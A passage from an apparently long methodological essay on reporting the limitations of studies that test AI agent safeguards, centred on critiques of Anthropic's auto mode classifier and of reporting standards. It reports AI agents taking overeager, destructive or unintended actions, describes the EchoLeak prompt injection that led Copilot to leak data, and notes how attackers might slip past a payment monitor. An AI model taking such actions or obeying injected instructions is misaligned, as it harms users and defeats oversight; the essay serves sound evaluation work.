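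Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a mathematical model to calculate what share of an agent's missed faults different audits would find and report. They assumed the model's parameters instead of measuring them. For an internal team that uses the agent's own model family, they assume that the reviewing model shares 90% of its misses with the agent, which implies that it catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, so it would report 5.9% of the faults the agent missed (0.60 × 9.9%).

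An outside firm that uses the same model family reaches only 8.9%, while an internal team with separate technology and tamper-evident records reaches 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that none of these figures is evidence about a deployed agent. Under other assumptions they consider, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 51.6% figure falls to 30.6%.

One of their conclusions doesn't depend on those parameters. If an operator can rewrite the logs without leaving a trace, an auditor who has only those logs can't detect the change, whoever pays the auditor. The grades are therefore useful as a list of facts to report, but nobody should use the percentages to correct a study's results.

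### Limits of outside review

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company as a client. Relying on a company for access can create a similar incentive, even without payment. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder, and needs such companies' cooperation for future work. Its published criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this has not kept it silent, but readers can't see what an assessor decided not to pursue.

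There also seem to be few organisations that can do this work. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR after their 2026 incidents. If one organisation investigates most of the serious cases, its blind spots will affect all of them, and it may not have enough staff to investigate several at once.

Redaction limits what readers can check even when the assessor has seen everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* contains the estimate of faster progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't examine.

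Affected organisations may ask for secrecy too. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude and described their real-world impact as minimal. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic did not name the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. Readers therefore can't ask most of those organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

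### What to state about funding, access and publication

A limitations section should state who paid for the study and which authors work for the developer, own shares in it or sell a competing product. It should say who chose the cases, what access the assessors requested and what the company refused. It should also say whether the company could edit, delay or block the paper, and what it redacted and why. These facts are more useful if the authors connect each one to a result.

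With invented figures, such a statement could read:

> The company that sells the permission check paid for this study, and two of the four authors work there. Our engineers labelled 60 of 2,000 sessions as failures. An outside reviewer drew 60 of the other 1,940 at random and found one more failure. At that rate, we missed about 32 failures in total, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 170. The reviewer read full transcripts but asked to run the model and was refused, so nobody outside the company has tested our explanation of why the failures happened. The company could remove customers' names from this paper but could not change, delay or block it.

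If the company can block publication, the authors should say so, even if it approved their paper without changes. Otherwise, readers would not know that the company could have suppressed other studies with less favourable results.

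## What existing reporting standards ask for

Most published standards for reporting on AI systems deal with tests of what a model can do. The best-practice document that NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, released in July leaves out safeguard testing, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. That draft also concentrates on model capabilities, as researchers at Princeton pointed out when they asked NIST to widen it. Anyone reporting a study of an agent's permission check therefore has to combine items from standards written for other purposes.

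### Standards for reporting evaluations

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological benchmark results. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist asks for the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during the test, the uncertainty of the scores and the results under alternative conditions. If an AI model graded the answers, developers should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other AI graders.

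The item on active mitigations matters because a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that a safeguard blocked the answer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays of the command guard raised a similar doubt.

STREAM also asks which results would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether the authors set these criteria in advance. For example, before testing a permission check, the authors might write that they will not claim a benefit if destructive actions fall by less than a fifth, so that readers can check the conclusion against that threshold.

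*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) covers AI evaluations in general. It groups recommendations from 52 papers into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The items include validity, test awareness and mitigations. Software fills in as much of each card as it can from existing databases, and authors may leave fields blank. The cards contain only items likely to appear in published material, so decisions such as pilot runs and preregistration belong in other records.

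Each score on a card can be traced to the exact test that produced it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of that benchmark. A claim that a safeguard "stops 95% of attacks" also needs to be traceable to its test, because the figure may come from one kind of attack on one version of the agent.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and makes ten recommendations, with a checklist for benchmark designers. The first is to include a limitations section that lists the risks the benchmark covers, those it excludes and its assumptions about deployment. For a benchmark of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), this section might list manipulation over several messages as an excluded risk.

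Yu and colleagues also want authors to call a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", and to weight it by how often the situation arises in use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were about 42 times as common in real conversations, so by this formula the model would answer about 130 times as many of them. The paper's figure for sexual content is lower than the formula gives, and its figure for violent content is higher, so readers should recalculate both before using them. The formula also applies to safeguards if authors replace "1 − refusal rate" with the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard lets through.

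Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) offers advice based on the company's own experience. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three priorities as defining the measurement before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also wants developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

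Ryan describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model does well on a test that counts refusals, but it fails to direct anyone in crisis towards help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful compliance. Studies of safeguards need both figures too, since Dai and Wang's rules also made the agent refuse legitimate work.

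### Standards for safeguards and incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published principles and a template for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. They cover safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they should stop and what this assumes.
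2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example by attacking them together or one at a time, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasons with relevant third parties.

The fourth step treats every result as temporary, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that passed its tests. A safeguard study could apply this by listing the changes, such as a new model version, after which readers should no longer rely on the result. In May 2025, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

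*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that a report on a single failure give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as random seeds, and the tools the agent had, including their versions and the actions they allowed. The report could also include redacted logs. Developers should keep the complete logs for investigators, including the model's written reasoning and the outputs of any guardrails, along with a history of changes to the system.

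EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what these fields would add. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could establish this from public advisories, but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for a request from the user, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the logs and Copilot's reasoning to tell which happened, and details of the patch to judge whether it was adequate.

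Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers a failure. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. This is similar to Anthropic's practice when they wrote, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. But a failure that goes unnoticed doesn't extend the storage period. By the time Wu noticed the empty notes, a 30-day log would no longer have shown how the problem began.

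In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action induced by prompt injection counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident on its own. A study that uses this definition will report fewer failures than one that counts every action outside the user's wishes.

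The practices also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask organisations to share incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, to give the public details as early as feasible. Near-misses are valuable to researchers because they include cases in which a safeguard worked, and public incident collections mostly lack such cases.

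### Who has to comply

Authors can ignore nearly all of these standards without penalty. NIST's guidance on evaluations is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about language-model benchmarks. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on a second draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own evaluations. The second draft does cover agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

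NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models.

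The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force because, although signing it is voluntary, it describes a way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of AI with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues found that a draft of the code asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis.

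Companies that sign the final code, published in July 2025, also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. The report has to describe the limitations of the safety mitigations and compare the model's risks when they are in place with its risks at full capability. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples help officials understand a test but are too few to reveal rare failures. Even if none of the five shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 45%.

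NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, can reject a paper submitted without the conference's checklist. One question on the checklist is whether the paper discusses its limitations. Authors must answer it, but they may answer no if they justify it, so the checklist does not guarantee a useful limitations section.

### Five questions for each standard

The table compares six voluntary standards on the main subjects of a safeguard study's limitations section. A dash means none of the items described above covers the subject.

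| Standard | Effect of the safeguard | Setting | Recall | Who or what labelled failures | Who had an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Partly: active mitigations and alternative conditions | Yes: model version and test set-up | – | Yes: human or AI graders, and their agreement | – |
| Evaluation Cards | Partly: mitigations | Yes: run settings and context | – | Partly: scoring and its validation | Partly: whether the developer or a third party reported the result |
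| Yu and colleagues' limitations section | – | Partly: assumptions about deployment | Partly: kinds of risk left out | – | – |
| Anthropic's guide | – | Yes: test configuration | Partly: AI graders checked against people | Yes: the same check | – |
| UK AISI's principles | Yes: attacks on the safeguards | Partly: expected attackers and assumptions | Partly: share of test attacks stopped | – | Partly: outsiders collect or assess evidence |
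| Ezell and colleagues' incident fields | Partly: guardrail outputs, kept for investigators | Yes: versions, settings and tools | – | – | – |

The standards cover the setting best, probably because benchmark authors already need those details to reproduce each other's scores. They cover recall much less well, and none of the six calls for reporting what share of real failures in live use the detectors found. Benchmark authors rarely face that question because they know which items are harmful, and an incident report begins with a failure someone has already noticed. UK AISI's principles come closest, since testers know which attacks they launched. But recall for planted failures can be well above recall for real ones, as it was in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's documentation audit.

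UK AISI's "yes" for the safeguard's effect also needs qualification, because an attack can fail when the model refuses on its own, without the safeguard. Repeating the attacks with the safeguard off would show when this happens, and the EU code's comparison of risks is a step toward this test. For failures that have already occurred, the standard of executed counterfactuals that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose would supply the missing evidence.

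These standards cover competing interests in the least detail. A report can identify a result as third-party without disclosing who paid for it or who could have stopped its publication. Some evaluators disclose more than the standards require. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin by stating that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so readers can see that the review did not test Anthropic's claims against raw transcripts. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback without altering any conclusion.

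### How often authors report limitations

In the most direct count for AI safety, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 72 (34%) explicitly specified the risks they left uncovered. Fewer benchmarks (36) distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

Medicine offers a rough comparison. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet et al., 2013) examined 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that 81 (27%) acknowledged no limitations. Only 5% mentioned one in the abstract. The 73% that acknowledged at least one limitation is not directly comparable with Yu and colleagues' 34%, because ter Riet and colleagues counted any limitation and Yu and colleagues counted only uncovered risks. Such counts also miss cases where authors disclose some weaknesses but leave out others they know about, as the *Lancet* authors did.

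Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields in the audit's documentation scheme. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the reproducibility settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

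These figures probably overstate how much authors leave out. Software and volunteers fill in the databases the audit relies on, so a setting that appears in a developer's paper may be missing from them. Outsiders often run standard testing software that logs its settings automatically, which could explain part of their lead. The scheme is also newer than most of the results, so a blank field does not mean anyone broke a rule they had accepted.

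For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the audit, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, readers cannot tell whether such a difference comes from the model or the test.

Some developers write limitations sections though no rule requires them to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists four limitations in its section on misalignment and has a separate list for its monitoring of internal use. Three of the four headings describe possible errors that would make the risk higher than Anthropic estimated, such as models having stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Giving the direction of error is more useful to readers than a general warning about uncertainty.

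These counts describe reports at one point in time, so they can't show whether standards improve reporting. Testing that would require comparing similar reports written with and without the standard. The evidence on uptake is discouraging, since Reuel and colleagues note that documentation people have to fill in by hand has historically not been widely adopted.

### Objections to reporting standards

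Critics object that a study can meet every reporting requirement and still be weak. McCaslin and colleagues accept part of this objection, stating that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation or its interpretation. A complete report can also lack an argument for its conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers publish dangerous-capability results but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

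The wording of an item affects how easily authors can satisfy it without thinking. They can answer "Does the paper discuss limitations?" with a yes and a paragraph about small samples. To answer "How many unflagged runs did someone review, and how many failures did they find?", they have to give two numbers or admit that nobody looked. STREAM's question about which results would have disproved the conclusion is also hard to answer with a stock phrase.

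The work that reporting requires is a more serious problem for small teams. Evaluation Cards reduces it by extracting information automatically, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Neither helps with measurements that nobody has made. Recording the model version and permissions takes minutes, but reviewing 500 unflagged runs takes about a week. A standard could accept "not measured" as an answer as long as it appears beside the main result, which takes very little effort and still warns the reader.

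Publishing some details could help attackers. For example, they could get past a monitor if a paper explained that it passes any payment with a plausible amount and recipient. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which METR gets access like an employee's and evaluators publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Outside review works only if the reviewers can see enough to check the claims, so METR has proposed minimum access for investigators.

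Having to keep methods secret is also rarely a reason to withhold results. A company can publish the share of dangerous actions that its monitor missed without publishing the commands involved.

Authors may also fear that reporting limitations will count against them. A reviewer could reject a paper for a weakness that its authors disclosed, and a company that reports 47% recall may look worse than a competitor that never measured it. NeurIPS tells authors that it instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, though reviewers may not always comply. A shared standard helps with the comparison between companies. If both have to complete the same field, customers can see the competitor's "not measured" next to the 47% and ask why.

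## Writing and checking the limitations section

Nearly all authors write a limitations section when a conference requires one. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, introduced the requirement in 2022 and 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, found that only 45 of the 15,944 papers accepted since then had no passage on limitations. Useful discussion of limitations is rarer. *Poor reporting quality of observational clinical studies comparing treatments of COVID-19* checked 147 medical studies against the STROBE checklist and found that five (3.4%) adequately discussed limitations and potential bias.

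### From a list of threats to a written entry

Authors can start from the study's main claim, written in one sentence, and then work through six steps:

1. List the threats to the claim. Ask what else could explain the result, where it might not hold, how many failures went unseen, who or what labelled them, and who stood to gain.
2. Ask someone outside the project to make a separate list. *BAGELS* (2025), a collection of limitations from scientific papers, includes peer reviews because reviewers frequently name weaknesses that the authors left out.
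3. Estimate how far each threat could move the main result, and set aside those that could not change the conclusion.
4. Rank the rest by how much they could change the conclusion and how likely they are to do so.
5. Write an entry for each, giving its cause, the likely direction and size of the error, what the authors did about it and what remains.
6. Put the gravest one in the abstract and beside the number it affects.

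Take the earlier permission check example, with 2,500 sessions recorded before the company switched the check on and 2,500 after. Destructive actions fell from 125 sessions to 50, a reduction of 60%. The authors might sort their threats like this:

| Threat | Effect on the 60% | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers took a safety course the week before the check began | Could explain all of it | Abstract, and beside the 60% |
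| Detectors may have found a different share of actions once the check was on | Could be 28% to 78%, if they found between 50% and 90% each time | Limitations section |
| Chance | 45% to 71%, treating sessions as independent | Interval beside the 60% |
| Two reviewers disagreed about five actions | 56% at worst | Methods section |

The study covers only one company, which limits where the claim applies, so this restriction belongs in the wording of the claim. It is not in the table because it does not make the 60% wrong for that company.

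The entry for the safety course could read:

> The 60% reduction is probably larger than the check's own effect. In the week before we switched the check on, our engineers took a course on using the agent safely, and more careful requests could explain part of the fall. Among the 12 engineers who missed the course, destructive actions fell from 30 of 600 sessions to 15 of 600, a reduction of 50% (95% interval 8% to 73%, treating sessions as independent). These engineers may have picked up advice from colleagues, so the check's own effect could be smaller still.

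Authors sometimes cannot estimate the size of an error, or even its direction. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviews of environmental research, advises against making an uninformed guess in that case. Authors can still calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn the conclusion, as in the earlier example of unmeasured recall.

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers to develop a similar set of exercises. They drew on a process from medicine in which authors also explain which alternative methods they could have used and why they did not. If the explanation is "we had no budget to review unflagged sessions", the next team knows to fund that review.

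### Weak and strong wording

A strong entry usually contains a number or a mechanism that belongs to this study alone. The figures below are invented.

| Weak | Strong |
|---|---|
| Our detectors may have missed some failures. | We reviewed 500 of the 9,960 unflagged runs and found two failures, so our detectors probably missed about 40 (95% interval 5 to 143). |
| An AI model labelled the failures, which may introduce bias. | An AI model labelled the failures. It missed 6 of the 20 that two people found in a random sample and added none, so our count is probably about 30% too low. |
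| The results may not generalise. | All our users had helped to write the check. We expect more wrongful blocks where users phrase their requests less precisely. |

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), for example, reports both the direction and the cause of an error in its measurements. The paper examines how many of the security rules that people write for coding agents could be enforced by the agents' built-in controls. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, which the paper says is well above what human labels support. It explains that the classifier counts a whole rule as covered when it detects a command or file path that a control could block, even if the control cannot express the rule's full condition.

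### Common faults

Boilerplate is the easiest fault to spot, because the same sentence would fit just as well in another paper. Thaeprasit and colleagues used an AI model to sort the contents of 16,067 limitations sections and found that 75% mention future work. Readers of a sentence such as "Future work should test more models" learn what the study did not do, but not whether its result might be wrong.

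A limitation can also be specific and well written but missing from the abstract, which is all that many people read. In the abstract, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi gives the number of outdated-documentation failures and states in the same sentence that most of them came from one audit day. In the permission check example, "the check reduced destructive actions by 60%" could become "destructive actions fell by 60% after we introduced the check, but a safety course the week before may explain part of the fall".

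Another fault is a mitigation that does not address the threat, such as recording another 5,000 sessions at the same company when the threat is that the study covers only one. The fault is harder to notice when the mitigation addresses part of the threat. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and used an AI model to label 253 actions as safe or unsafe. A person checked 50 of the labels and disagreed with six. Ji and colleagues report that reversing those six would move the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But nobody checked the other 203 labels, and at the same rate of disagreement about 30 of the 253 would be in dispute. If all 30 were allowed actions that the model had wrongly called unsafe, the miss rate would be 76%. Their conclusion still holds under this larger correction, which is the one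 needed to test it.

Some authors turn a limitation into support for their thesis. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 29% of limitations sections restate the method's strong performance and 13% praise the method. In a safeguard study, this might read, "Our detectors probably missed some destructive actions, so the check is even more valuable than our figures suggest." That follows only if the check also prevented actions the detectors would have missed. If the detectors missed more actions once the check was on, the check is less valuable than the figures suggest.

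Authors can make the same mistake with a figure that has two explanations. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal by the auto mode classifier, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and at that rate a session of 26 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶). False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure. Someone would have to review a sample of the refusals to find out whether they did.

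### Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode

Anthropic has published two sets of results for the auto mode classifier. In March 2026, it reported three tests:

| Test set | Cases | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

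Anthropic did not publish the intervals. For the 52 cases, the Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives the interval from the share missed (*p* = 9/52), the number of cases (*n* = 52) and *z* = 1.96:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 9.4% to 29.7%

Anthropic was candid about several weaknesses. It called the 17% "the honest number", explained how it had found the 52 actions and why there were so few, and described the classifier's usual mistakes. It wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and that it should not replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. It also reported the three results separately. Pooling the two sets of dangerous actions would have given a miss rate of 6.3%, determined almost entirely by the generated cases.

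The most serious problem with the 17% figure, as noted earlier, is that the 52 actions exclude any that nobody noticed. If there were 26 additional misses that nobody noticed, the rate would be 45%.

Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage on its "real overeagerness testset" and used that set to compare designs. This appears to be the same set of 52 actions. If so, the classifier had an advantage on these cases that it would not have on new ones, which is a second reason to expect a true miss rate above 17%. The size of this effect is unknown, and measuring it would require new cases.

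A reviewer should also ask for the raw counts. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, which doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figure may be an average over repeated runs, in which case the 17% may also be an average and "nine misses" only approximate.

The evaluation may also make the classifier look worse than it is. Anthropic does not say how it established that the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless. If some of the 40 or so that the classifier blocked were dangerous, its false-alarm rate is lower than 0.4%.

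The 52 actions came from Anthropic's own sessions, and other users may phrase their requests differently. Ji and colleagues' miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) comes from 128 requests written to leave the target or the risk unclear. Over a third of the actions in their test were of a kind that auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it did check. Ji and colleagues say that neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, since they built a stress test and Anthropic used accidents from ordinary work. The two results are compatible, but a company whose staff give vague instructions should not assume a 17% miss rate.

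### Anthropic's August 2026 tests

When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default on several plans, it wrote that auto mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure the company tested. It reported results from four studies, but only two compared auto mode with people.

The main example is the study of planted commands, in which the 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than developers protecting their own systems. But Anthropic states that the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. It is uncertain which effect was larger, though the lack of stakes seems likely to have mattered more.

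The planted commands probably favoured the classifier because they were "clearly dangerous" and the testers had not asked for them. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined in March came from misjudging the user's consent, which is rarely hard to judge when nobody requested the command.

Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If all 1,053 were different, the confidence interval for the classifier's 89% would be about 87% to 91%. If there were only ten, repeated across testers, and the classifier reliably blocked nine of them, the effective sample would be ten and the interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this study, which matters because a classifier could catch 100% of the planted commands by blocking every command.

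Despite these doubts, the claim that auto mode beats people who approve requests by habit is fairly secure for clearly dangerous commands. To match the classifier, the testers would have had to catch about 6.5 times as many commands as they did, or four times as many if the classifier's true recall were 55%, the pessimistic figure from the March data. The claim is much less secure for ambiguous requests, where the classifier caught only 19% in Ji and colleagues' test and nobody measured how people would do. The study does not test whether auto mode beats a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

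The second comparison with people used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged and an AI model had graded for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagging alone could also produce the difference. In a hypothetical example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involve such harm. If the pipeline flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions and flags in each mode.

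The other two studies tested the classifier on attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo hid some of its attacks from Anthropic for the second test, which guards against the tuning problem in the March data. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

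Trajectory Labs found that none of its 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But with auto mode off and no permission checks at all, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if it covers the same three models. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the zero is weak evidence of what it adds. The same test gives clearer evidence about a competitor's safeguard. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. Results for one product's reviewer don't carry over to another's, because both the models and the reviewers differ.

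Test results may also not carry over to later versions of the same product. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 in July. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. More people now rely on the classifier than during the tests, and they use it with a different version of the software.

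Anthropic built the classifier, ran or commissioned all of these tests except Ji and colleagues', and decided what to publish while preparing to make auto mode the default. The research vendor recorded the testers' decisions and Trajectory Labs ran its own attacks, so Anthropic had less influence over those results. But readers can't tell from either arrangement whether Anthropic left out other results.

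Coverage of these results shows why a limitation belongs beside its number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats Anthropic's warnings about the synthetic attacks and the untested browser extensions, which Anthropic had placed next to those results. It mentions paid testers beside the 13.6% and 89% figures, but not the test environment. Anthropic's own summary of that study had also omitted the environment, describing it a paragraph later. Vorwerck's article goes further and says that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than "developers" did when approving requests by hand. The result and its limit would have fit in one sentence: "In a test environment with no real code at stake, paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous planted commands and auto mode caught 89%."

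### A model limitations section

The draft below is one Anthropic might have written to cover the main results from March and August. It assumes that the 52 actions are the tuning set and that Anthropic did no relevant tests beyond those it reported.

> Auto mode's classifier caught 89% of planted dangerous commands and paid testers caught 13.6%, but we do not know how many dangerous actions it misses in everyday use. Our best estimate is 17%, from 52 real actions (95% interval 9% to 30%). The true rate is probably higher, because we included only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, and we tuned the classifier on the same cases. If another 26 dangerous actions went unnoticed and the classifier would have allowed them all, the rate would be 45%. We have not reviewed a random sample of the actions it allowed. The gap between the classifier and the testers is probably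 smaller for developers protecting their own code, because the testers had nothing at stake and the commands were clearly dangerous. The testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier, so we still expect it to do better than people who approve requests by habit. We did not compare it with careful reviewers. The 52 actions came from our own employees' sessions. Auto mode may miss more elsewhere, and outside researchers measured a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests. We have also changed the classifier since we measured the 17%. We built auto mode, ran or commissioned our tests and chose which results to publish.

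The abstract would then need one more sentence after the main result: "On 52 known dangerous actions from real use, auto mode missed 17%, which is probably an underestimate."

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What is the main claim in one sentence, and do the title or abstract claim more?
2. Which model version, harness, permissions, users and dates does the evidence cover?
3. What counts as a failure, and does a blocked attempt count?
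4. What happened in comparable runs without the safeguard, and were there enough failures for it to prevent?
5. How often did the safeguard block harmless actions in the same test?
6. How many cases remain if repeated runs and near-copies count once?
7. Do the percentages match whole numbers of cases, and do they have intervals?
8. How did the authors find the failures, and which kinds would that search miss?
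9. How many unflagged cases did someone review, and how many failures did they find?
10. If the authors planted failures, how do these differ from real ones?
11. Did the authors tune the safeguard on the cases they used to test it?
12. Did logging, detectors or review change between the conditions?
13. Did the agent's reasoning mention a test, and what did it think the test measured?
14. Who or what labelled the failures, and could they see the safeguard's verdict?
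15. Did any AI model judge its own work or that of a related model?
16. Who paid for the study, chose the cases and could have stopped publication?
17. In which direction could each limitation move the result, and by how much?
18. Does each mitigation address the threat it is meant to reduce?
19. Do the abstract and the sentence with the main number both mention the gravest limitation?
20. Which threat would a critic name that the authors have not?
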